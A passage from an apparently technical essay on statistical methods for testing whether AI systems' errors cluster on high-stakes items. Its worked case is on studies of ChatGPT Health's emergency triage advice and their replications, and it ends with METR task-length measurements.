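*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) calculates the tilt for a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. Of the 150 questions, 93 concerned life safety (weight 3), 50 concerned compliance or property (weight 2), and 7 were general (weight 1). Over 97 runs under various experimental conditions, the mean tilt was +0.005, or half a percentage point. The tilt was positive in 71 runs, zero in 9, and negative in 17. Among the 95 runs with detailed records,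 the 95% interval contained zero in 87, lay entirely above zero in 8, and lay entirely below zero in none.

This null result comes from a test that could hardly have shown a large tilt. The weights add up to 386, so the weighted error rate can be at most 3 × 150 / 386 = 1.166 times the unweighted rate, an increase of about 17%. In the runs with any errors, weighting raised the rate by about 4% on average. If the two lower tiers fail equally often, that is the increase we would see if life-safety questions failed about one and a half times as often as the others. If they failed twice as often, weighting would still raise the rate by only about 6%.

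The 71 positive runs aren't strong evidence of clustering either, because they reuse the same questions. The weights were also unreliable, because a blind re-rating matched the originals on only 91 of 150 questions, with a kappa of 0.226. I therefore read the result as showing no strong clustering, though a moderate association is still possible.

### Regression and the identification problem

The table treats all hard items as equally hard, and the tilt ignores difficulty. A regression can use the exact scores and combine results from several AI models. Logistic regression is the usual choice for pass-or-fail results. It predicts the log-odds of failure, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of failure. The log-odds are −2.2 when p is 10% and 0 when p is 50%.

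When several models answer the same items, their results on an item tend to be similar. Statisticians allow for this with random effects, which are adjustments for each item and each model that the regression treats as draws from a bell curve. NIST demonstrated this approach on its 22 models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, extends it to items grouped into topics and topics grouped into wider domains. Estimates for groups with little data are based partly on data from the other groups, which pulls them towards the average. This helps when a cell has fewer than 20 results.

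The obvious way to add stakes to an IRT model doesn't work. Let sᵢ be the stakes of item i, bᵢ its difficulty and θⱼ the ability of AI model j:

**log-odds of failure = bᵢ + βsᵢ − θⱼ**

If every item has its own free difficulty, the data can't determine β. Suppose a low-stakes item (s = 0) and a high-stakes item (s = 1) have log-odds of failure of −2 and −1 for a model of average ability. The first item's difficulty must be −2, but the second's could be −2 with stakes adding 1, −1 with stakes adding nothing, or 2 with stakes subtracting 3. All three explanations make the same predictions for every model, so testing more models wouldn't help.

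Jo and Wilson (2026) describe a similar problem with question wording in *Position*. A term for the effect of wording can absorb item properties or the model's ability unless the evaluator assumes that the effect averages to zero. An evaluator studying stakes also has to add an assumption or ask a narrower question.

### Regressing difficulty on stakes

One solution is to stop treating difficulties as free and let stakes explain part of them:

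**bᵢ = α + βsᵢ + εᵢ**

**log-odds of failure = α + βsᵢ + εᵢ − θⱼ**

Here α is the average difficulty of items with zero stakes, and εᵢ is whatever else makes item i easy or hard, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The regression assumes that εᵢ is unrelated to stakes, so β includes every difference in difficulty that comes with higher stakes. β can show whether high-stakes items are harder for these models as a group, but not why.

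This is a form of explanatory IRT. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces the approach from Gerhard Fischer's 1973 linear logistic test model to a general framework Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson published in 2004. Fischer's model treats difficulty as a weighted sum of an item's features, without the εᵢ term. *Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (2020) applies Fischer's model to volunteers identifying animals in photographs, using features such as the camera and the species to model difficulty instead of estimating it separately for each image.

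Leaving out εᵢ is risky when studying stakes, because the regression then assumes that items with the same stakes are equally hard. Suppose 20 models answer 200 items, half of them high-stakes, and difficulty has a standard deviation of 1.5 among items with equal stakes. The standard error of β can't fall below 1.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.21, however many models take the test. A regression without εᵢ treats the 4,000 answers as independent. If a fifth of them are failures, it gives a standard error of about 0.08, so chance differences between items can look like an effect of stakes.

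The stakes effect may also vary between models. Replacing β with β + βⱼ, where βⱼ is a random adjustment for model j, allows for this. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies of automatic marking, found that regressions whose only random effects were intercepts could give over-optimistic or unstable conclusions.

### Comparing models on the same items

An evaluator can instead keep the free difficulties and test whether stakes affect some models more than others:

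**log-odds of failure = bᵢ − θⱼ + δⱼsᵢ, with the δⱼ adding up to zero**

Educational testers call this pattern differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if test-takers from two groups have different chances of success on it despite having the same ability. Here the comparison is between AI models, and a positive δⱼ means model j does worse on high-stakes items than expected from its other results.

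Suppose two models both fail 10% of low-stakes items, but one fails 20% of high-stakes items and the other 30%. If we ignore variation in difficulty within each group, the second model's log-odds of failure rise by 0.54 more than the first's, so δ is −0.27 for the first and +0.27 for the second. If both had failed 30% of high-stakes items, δ would be zero for both, although failures would be three times as common on high-stakes items. A DIF test can therefore show that one model has a particular problem with high-stakes items, but it can't detect a problem all the models share.

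An item's difficulty can shift considerably between groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated benchmark items with their English versions. On average, 48.3% of the items in a set of grade school maths problems showed significant differential item functioning, as did 31.8% in MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. These comparisons were between languages, but they give reason not to assume that an item is equally hard in every setting.

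A model may also do unusually well or badly on individual items for reasons unrelated to stakes, such as having memorised a question. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* represents these effects with a separate term for each pair of model and item. The evaluator has to run each item several times to tell a lasting effect from random variation. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) takes a more exploratory approach. It places models and items on a map where, after allowing for ability and difficulty, a model is less likely to succeed on items that are further from it. If the high-stakes items lay far from one model, that would be a reason to test for DIF.

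### Adjusting for difficulty measured elsewhere

The third regression adds a difficulty score dᵢ from another source, such as people's results or ratings of what each item demands:

**log-odds of failure = α + βsᵢ + γdᵢ + εᵢ − θⱼ**

β compares items with different stakes but the same measured difficulty. If the difficulty score comes from other AI models' failures, it already includes any effect of stakes that those models share, and β measures much the same thing as a DIF test. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) adds that a single model's errors reflect both an item's difficulty and that model's own weaknesses, so one other model is a poor source of difficulty scores.

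Adjusting for a noisy difficulty score removes only part of the effect of difficulty, so any stakes effect that remains may still be due to difficulty. In a linear version of this regression, suppose that failure depends only on true difficulty, which has a correlation of 0.5 with stakes. Without adjustment, the standardised effect of stakes appears to be 0.50. Adjusting for a difficulty score with a reliability of 0.6 reduces it to 0.24, although the true effect is zero.

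Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on the question. Adjustment is right if a developer wants to know whether stakes matter in themselves. If the effect of stakes disappears after adjustment, that suggests working on hard cases in general, but if it remains, that suggests looking for something else about the high-stakes cases, such as unusual wording or excessive caution.

Adjusting for difficulty is wrong if a hospital wants to know where harm will fall. In the earlier example, where 90 of the 100 critical cases were hard, the system failed 28% of critical cases and 19.1% of routine ones. The unadjusted stakes effect is about 0.50 in log-odds. Adjusting for difficulty reduces it to zero, but patients in critical cases still face the higher failure rate. Often the same feature makes a case both hard and dangerous. A patient who takes six drugs is harder to advise and more likely to be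 harmed by bad advice, and adjusting for difficulty would hide part of that risk.

### Effects that depend on the scale

It is natural to ask next whether stakes matter more among hard cases than among easy ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the answer can depend on the scale. Suppose a system has these failure rates:

| Difficulty | Low stakes | High stakes | Difference | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
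|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Hard | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Measured in percentage points, stakes matter twice as much among hard cases as among easy ones, but measured as a ratio of failure rates, they matter less. In log-odds there is no interaction, because high stakes add ln 2.25, or 0.81, in both rows. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that changing the scale can remove some interactions entirely. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Finding an interaction on one of these scales is therefore unsurprising.

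*Annual Research Review*, writing about developmental disorders, recommends the additive scale for public health and a multiplicative one for some questions about mechanisms. Planning for harm is closer to public health, because twenty extra failures per 100 cases are worse than ten regardless of how the odds change. If high stakes raise the failure rate among hard cases and lower it among easy ones, the effect is safer to interpret because it reverses on all of these scales.

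In the crossed sample, the choice of scale affects the conclusion. In percentage points, the stakes effect is 10 points larger among hard cases than among easy ones, with an interval of roughly 4 to 16. In log-odds, the interaction is 0.81 with an interval from −0.43 to 2.05, so the same 1,200 results aren't enough to tell whether there is an interaction on that scale. The easy cells have only six failures each, which leaves their log-odds very uncertain.

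Adjusting for difficulty can also change the odds ratio for stakes even when difficulty and stakes are unrelated. If half the cases at each level of stakes in the table above are hard, the overall failure rates are 25% and 40%, which gives an odds ratio of 2.0, compared with 2.25 after adjusting for difficulty. This change isn't a sign that difficulty was distorting the stakes effect. The average difference in failure rates is 15 points with or without adjustment, so it is better for comparing results before and after adjustment.

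The same issue affects claims about how steeply performance falls as items get harder. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 models grade students' answers and sorted the answers into five bands of difficulty. In the hardest band of one dataset, Gemma-3-12B graded 16.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B only 2.1%. The bands were based on the same models' failures, so some decline was inevitable. Under the fitted IRT model, an extra unit of difficulty also lowers every grader's log-odds of being correct by the same amount, so graders of different ability would lose accuracy at different rates even if they were equally sensitive to difficulty. The models' slopes on the two datasets correlated at 0.838, which suggests a stable trait, but that trait could partly be overall ability.

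### Resampling whole items

The tilt has no simple interval formula when each item has several results, so evaluators often use a bootstrap. They draw items at random with replacement until they have as many as the original test had, recalculate the tilt, and repeat this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated tilts forms the interval. In a crossed sample, they should draw separately within each cell so the cell sizes stay the same.

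Each draw has to take an item together with all its results. Treating three runs of one question as three separate questions ignores the design effect, and if the three results always match, the interval will be too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. In the building-regulation study, He first resampled individual records for a related measure and found those intervals too narrow. If several items are versions of one case or share a passage, the evaluator should draw them as a group.

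Resampling items also suits the usual purpose of the test. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that a system's failures cluster on high-stakes cases is normally about the wider population, so the interval has to account for variation in which items the evaluator happened to choose.

The bootstrap is unreliable for small tests. In Arawjo's simulations, its intervals were nearly always too narrow with fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo strongly advises against using them for tests that small. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that ignoring how results were grouped could produce spurious differences between models. Resampling whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount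 of data. Regressions with random effects were the most stable on the agent benchmark, so they seem the better choice for small or heavily grouped tests.

### Multiple comparisons

An evaluator who tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect when none exists. The best protection is to name one main test in advance, such as the tilt or the stakes effect among hard cases, and label all other tests exploratory.

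For the remaining tests, a correction can limit either the chance of any false finding or the expected share of false findings. Suppose four subgroups have p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Only 0.004 passes. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings and uses thresholds of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Cong and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method to look for features of student answers that are associated with difficulty. That method suits exploratory searches, while Holm's method suits a claim that a particular subgroup is unsafe.

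When comparisons share items, simple corrections can be too strict. Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method, which accounts for the correlation between tests, but only when there are at least 30 items. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a multilevel regression needs no correction because it estimates all the effects together. The regression pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which makes false alarms less likely but doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, so an evaluator who relies on it should still report how many subgroups it included.

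### Systems that rarely fail

Clustering is hardest to detect in systems that almost never fail. Suppose high stakes multiply the odds of failure by 2.25, as before, but the failure rate on low-stakes cases is only 0.2%. The rate on high-stakes cases is then about 0.45%. With 300 cases at each level, the evaluator can expect about 0.6 failures on low-stakes cases and 1.3 on high-stakes cases. About one test in seven will have no failures at either level.

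*Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* shows by simulation that as scores approach the top or bottom of a scale, the difference between two groups shrinks towards zero and its interval narrows, so equivalence tests wrongly favour the conclusion that the groups are equivalent. In the example above, an evaluator who treats differences below one percentage point as negligible could, with enough cases, conclude that stakes make no difference, even though the system fails high-stakes cases more than twice as often.

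Regression doesn't solve this problem. If one cell has no failures, the estimated effect is infinite unless the evaluator adds a prior, just as the estimated difficulty of an item is infinite if every model fails it. Harder items at every level of stakes give more information, as long as they resemble cases from actual use. If such items aren't available, the evaluator can report the largest ratio of failure rates consistent with the data, along with the difference in percentage points.

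## A worked case: triage advice from ChatGPT Health

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health guidance to the public. Two days later, a team at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing its triage advice (how urgently a patient needs care). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than those patients needed. The study's supplementary tables give the raw counts, so readers can check the basis for that figure.

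### How the test worked

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 medical fields, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and lab results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, covering every combination of four details: the patient's race (black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether someone had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious", and whether there was an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. That made 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

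The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating and exactly one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

If ChatGPT Health would normally ask a clarifying question, it had to choose a letter anyway.

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide the right triage level for each vignette. Thirty vignettes were "clear" cases with one correct level, and the other 30 were "edge" cases where two neighbouring levels were acceptable. The physicians agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. But all three co-wrote the study, and one had compiled the guidelines they all used, so other doctors might agree with them less.

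The correct level works reasonably well as a stakes score, because delay is usually more dangerous for patients who need care sooner.

### Accuracy at each level of urgency

These are the results for the clear cases:

| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 4 | 128 | 45 (35.2%) | 83 (64.8%) | impossible |
| B (weeks) | 4 | 128 | 119 (93.0%) | 1 (0.8%) | 8 (6.2%) |
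| C (24–48 hours) | 5 | 160 | 123 (76.9%) | 35 (21.9%) | 2 (1.2%) |
| D (emergency) | 2 | 64 | 31 (48.4%) | impossible | 33 (51.6%) |
| All | 15 | 480 | 318 (66.2%) | 119 (24.8%) | 43 (9.0%) |

Some reports gave ChatGPT Health's accuracies at the two extremes of urgency as error rates. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), for example, describes the system as most error-prone in non-urgent (35%) and emergency (48%) scenarios. The actual error rates are 64.8% and 51.6%, so the mistake also makes the emergencies look like the group with more errors. The study's abstract probably caused the confusion by putting the two accuracy figures right after the words "most dangerous failures".

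Under-triage was strongly associated with stakes. Its rate was 9.0% over all clear cases but 51.6% on emergencies, which made up 13% of the responses and 77% of the under-triage. This comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the 9.0% includes 128 responses to cases at level A, the least urgent level, where under-triage was impossible. At levels B and C, where it was possible, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 10 of 288 responses, or 3.5%. The rate on emergencies was about 15 times as high.

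The result changes if every wrong level counts as a failure. With stakes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four levels, the plain error rate is 33.8% and the weighted rate is 30.7%, so the severity tilt is −3.0 percentage points, towards low-stakes cases. If only under-triage counts, the same 480 responses give a tilt of +4.8 points, towards high-stakes cases. Counting only under-triage seems better for measuring harm to patients, because most of the over-triage at level A was by one level and ChatGPT Health never sent any of those patients to an emergency department, though unnecessary appointments do have a cost.

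### What the emergency figure rests on

The 64 emergency responses come from only two scenarios. One is a 36-year-old man or woman whose asthma attack has lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler. The other is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health under-triaged each of them:

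| Emergency | With measurements | Symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 (0%) |
| All six | 18 of 96 | 15 of 96 | 33 of 192 (17%) |

All 33 under-triaged responses recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health often identified the warning signs but gave more weight to reassuring signs, such as the patient still being able to speak in full sentences.

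Pooling all six scenarios lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, but neither figure estimates the rate for emergencies in general, because the scenarios are not a sample of real emergencies. The pooled figure depends on how many textbook cases the team added. With eight such cases instead of four, and still no failures among them, it would have been 10%. The team also ran the textbook cases on January 27, more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

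All six scenarios have the same stakes score, but their failure rates range from 0% to 88%. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the variation, because ChatGPT Health recognises classic presentations but misses emergencies where the danger depends on how the illness is likely to progress. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives the public the same explanation.

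The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The team chose the textbook cases after seeing the failures on the other two, so the difficulty labels weren't independent of the results. Ketoacidosis without lab results should be a hard case under this explanation, but ChatGPT Health got it right all 16 times. The under-triage rate across the five scenarios other than asthma is 5 of 160, or 3%. Even if the team had labelled the scenarios beforehand, the two "hard" ones would have a 1 in 15 chance of having the two highest failure rates by luck.

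The 16 variants don't help much with this problem because responses to the same scenario are strongly correlated. The two scenarios' failure rates differ so much that the estimated correlation is about 0.67. With 32 responses per scenario, the resulting design effect means the 64 responses carry about as much information as three independent ones. If all 64 were independent, the 95% interval for the under-triage rate would be 40% to 63%. With an effective sample of three, it is roughly 13% to 88%, and even that is too narrow because two scenarios are too few to estimate the correlation well.

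A reviewer made both points in the published *Peer Review File*, noting that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that the model wasn't truly being tested 960 times if the variants barely affected its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the emergency sample was small but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients. The published paper adds that whether the problem extends to other acute conditions remains untested.

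Two scenarios can show that a failure exists. ChatGPT Health gave the same answer to one asthma case in 28 of 32 attempts, so this wasn't a random slip, and if the physicians' label is right, the product had a dangerous fault. That is enough reason for OpenAI to investigate, but it doesn't support the conclusion many readers drew about emergencies in general. For example, *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, an analysis by a patient safety specialist, concludes that ChatGPT Health "systematically under-triaged" medical emergencies.

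In twelve edge cases, which covered a wider range of conditions, the physicians accepted either C or D, and ChatGPT Health chose C in 73% of the 384 responses. This suggests that it tends to choose C over D in general, not only for asthma. None of those choices counted as errors, so the emergency figure depends heavily on which cases the physicians classed as clear. If they had also accepted C for the asthma attack, the figure would have been 5 of 32, or 16%.

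Another widely reported finding also rests on very few scenarios. ChatGPT Health can display a banner linking to a suicide crisis line, and Ramaswamy and colleagues report that it appeared less often when the risk was higher. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had a method in mind and 23 of 96 when the patient didn't. However, all 16 came from one vignette and all 23 from the two versions of one scenario. The counts clearly show that the banner was unreliable, but they are weak evidence that it was less reliable for patients at higher risk.

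### The same vignettes in four formats

Critics also questioned the prompt, because people don't normally ask a chatbot for a single letter or forbid it to ask questions. To test how much this matters, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (first posted March 2026; latest version October 2026) ran six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the original 60 vignettes in four formats. Their paper is titled *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In two formats, they kept the original wording, with or without its instructions on how to answer. In the other two, they rewrote each vignette as a message that a patient might send, and asked for either an ordinary reply or one letter. Two language models converted each free-text reply to a letter.

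| Format | Accuracy, all vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer instructions removed | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message, free-text reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message, one-letter reply | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Removing the answer instructions lowered overall accuracy by about one point but doubled under-triage of the emergencies. An evaluator who checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the instructions made almost no difference.

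The 50% is close to the original 52%, but it comes from quite different answers. In free text, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The original scale has no level for same-day care between "within 24–48 hours" (C) and "now", so the judges had to pick one of the two, and they usually picked C. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was rated C.

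The result also depended on the judge. When the models answered the original wording without its instructions, one judge put 11 of the 24 emergency replies (46%) below D, and the other put 6 of the same 24 (25%) below D. The reported 35.4% is the average of those two rates.

With either one-letter format, the models under-triaged only one vignette, the asthma attack described by symptoms alone. With the original prompt, the six models chose D in 4 of 12 runs of that vignette and in all 36 runs of the other three. The replication therefore also found failures concentrated on a single case, but it doesn't show whether that case is unusually hard or has a questionable label.

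Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review a sample of replies, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the judges' labels. The physician considered the advice safe in 20 of 23 replies. On the contested replies, the physician's own choice of level was within the benchmark's accepted range less than half the time. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for such a patient. One reviewer isn't enough to overturn a label that three physicians agreed on, but the disagreement matters because 28 of the 33 failures depend on that label.

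The effect of format doesn't always go in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, five models answered 17 scenarios that language models had helped to write, and scored 6.4 points higher with natural messages than with the restrictive prompt. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in all 25 runs when they could reply freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Early versions of the paper were titled "Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure". After finding the opposite effect on the original vignettes, the researchers changed the title and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation fixes triage failures.

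A related study suggests that the effect arises when the model answers. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave the same vignettes to three small open-weight models. Replying in free text raised accuracy by 16.7 points for Gemma 3 4B but lowered it by 10 points for Gemma 3 12B. It also lowered accuracy by 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B, though that difference could easily be chance. In both formats, a simple classifier could identify the emergencies almost perfectly from each model's internal activity while it read the case. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. The models may therefore register the urgency of a case without expressing it in their answer, although the study doesn't rule out other differences between the formats.

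### Does the format explain the original result?

The replication only partly isolates the effect of scoring, because each format produced new replies and the models may have given different advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their design shows sensitivity to format but can't separate format from capability. They also note that the one-letter format forbade an explanation while the original prompt required one, and that judges assessed only the free-text replies. Their significance tests also ignore that many responses share a scenario.

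They tested models through developers' programming interfaces, not ChatGPT Health itself, and used only the basic version of each vignette, without the 16 variants. They therefore compare their emergency results with ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic versions. One of those four answers was below D. That rate of 25% is closer to their 17% than to 52%, but with so few answers it is consistent with either.

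The reviewer's complaint that the variants add little may be fair for ChatGPT Health but wrong for some other models. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for a ketoacidosis case without lab results in all eight variants where nobody had commented on the symptoms, but in only one of the eight where someone had.

The format can't easily explain the errors on the asthma case that included measurements. ChatGPT Health under-triaged it in 13 of 16 variants, while the six other models, given the same prompt, chose D in all 12 runs. The cause could be the underlying model, the way OpenAI set up the product, or the details added in the variants. Overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed this difference. If either acceptable level counts as correct in edge cases, ChatGPT Health was right in about 81% of its 960 responses, almost exactly the average of the six models.

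### OpenAI's response and later tests

OpenAI objected to the single-turn format. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company built the chatbot for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions, not to give one recommendation from one prompt. According to Gizmodo, the company also said that such questions can change the assessment of risk. The replication gives this objection some support. Of the free-text replies, 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question.

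But a conversation can also make the advice worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their vignettes were an easier test than real use, because users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Ranji describes a randomised study in which language models gave accurate triage advice on their own, but were much less accurate when members of the public supplied the information. Follow-up questions help only if the chatbot asks the right ones and the patient answers them accurately.

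In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that physicians had found fewer missed red flags and missed referrals in replies from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, than in replies from older models or replies written by physicians. The post gives no under-triage rate for emergencies and doesn't mention the Mount Sinai study. Mount Sinai said in February that the team would keep testing updated versions. Neither OpenAI's post nor the replication shows whether ChatGPT Health still gives the same answer to the asthma case.

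ChatGPT Health's confidence ratings didn't help identify its errors. They averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared in comparisons within the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found something similar with 112 vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence every time, so reviewing only the low-confidence answers would have missed these errors.

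### What a better study would contain

The biggest improvement would be more emergency scenarios. If the true under-triage rate is near 50%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 independent scenarios. This wouldn't require more queries, since the same 960 could cover 240 scenarios with four variants each instead of 30 scenarios with 32. But writing and grading the extra scenarios would take much more of the physicians' time.

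To test whether difficulty explains the failures, clinicians who haven't seen any results should label each scenario as textbook or atypical. The study needs both kinds at every level of urgency. Researchers should run all the scenarios within the same few days on the same version of the product.

Physicians who didn't write the study should set the correct levels, and the report should show the under-triage rate with and without the cases they disagree on. The scale also needs a level for same-day care, and the results should show how far off each error was. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) reports the size of errors for two triage systems, PLT and rPLT, on 10,030 patient encounters, 1,185 of them at the most urgent of five levels. PLT under-triaged 67% of these most urgent cases and rPLT 85%. PLT was nearly always off by just one level, but rPLT was off by two or more in 45% of these cases.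 The under-triage rates alone would make the systems look much more alike than they are.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing matched formats and reporting how often the judges disagree. They think the most important missing experiment is a conversation in which researchers script the patient's answers in advance. If the chatbot asked about ketones, it would get a reading, and researchers would score the advice it gave next instead of treating its opening question as the final answer. The script should also include patients who don't know the reading or never reply, as happens with some real patients.

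## What measurements of errors have found

The emergency figure in the triage study came from a handful of scenarios. Other researchers have measured errors on far more items, but most rated the items by difficulty and only a few rated them by stakes.

### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested three families of language models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They scored each item by how hard people would find it. Errors clustered on the hard items, becoming more common as difficulty rose, but the models made some errors at every level of difficulty. Newer models also answered many questions that older ones had avoided, and often got them wrong.

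Those models are long out of date. The best current models make far fewer errors on easy questions, but they still make some. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, and the best result was 92.4%.

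Requiring several correct answers in a row lowers any score that starts below 100%. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Much of the drop to 85.8% could therefore come from this arithmetic rather than from a separate kind of unreliability. The drop still matters to anyone who needs an automated task to work every time.

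The exam probably overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. Each group started from a seed question, and Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. As with the grammar sentences in M-GATE, selecting questions this way can greatly raise the error rate. The finding from 2024 therefore still holds in a weaker form, since the best models still fail some easy questions, but people may have to search for them.

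All the exam's questions are easy for people, so it can't show whether errors rise with difficulty. The errors did cluster on visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A developer who sorted cases only by how hard they are for people would miss this pattern.

### Longer tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. They gave models mainly software tasks, ranging from a few seconds to many hours. The models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. Failures were therefore strongly clustered on the tasks that were hardest by this measure,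 though longer tasks also give a system more chances to make a mistake.

METR summarises each model by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success. The estimate comes from a logistic curve:

**log-odds of failure = β × log₂(task length / 50% time horizon)**

β is the increase in the log-odds of failure each time the task length doubles. The larger it is, the more strongly failures cluster on long tasks. The time horizon alone doesn't reveal β, but METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, and the two together determine it. At the 80% horizon, the log-odds of failure are −ln 4, or −1.39, so β is 1.39 divided by the number of doublings between the two horizons.

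In November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. These imply a β of 0.59 for the first model and 0.41 for the second, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 and 1.5 respectively. The fitted curves give these failure rates:

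| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 4% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 19% | 21% |
| 8 hours | 72% | 57% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the longer 50% horizon, but according to these curves it fails more of the short tasks, so a company automating many small jobs might do better with the other model. The difference between the curves is uncertain, because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon alone ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

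Later models' success rates fall only on much longer tasks, which makes the decline harder to measure. In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The model could complete nearly all the tasks in the collection, so there were few failures from which to estimate the curve. The same ceiling problem makes clustering hard to detect in any system that rarely fails.

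### Difficulty as the models rate it

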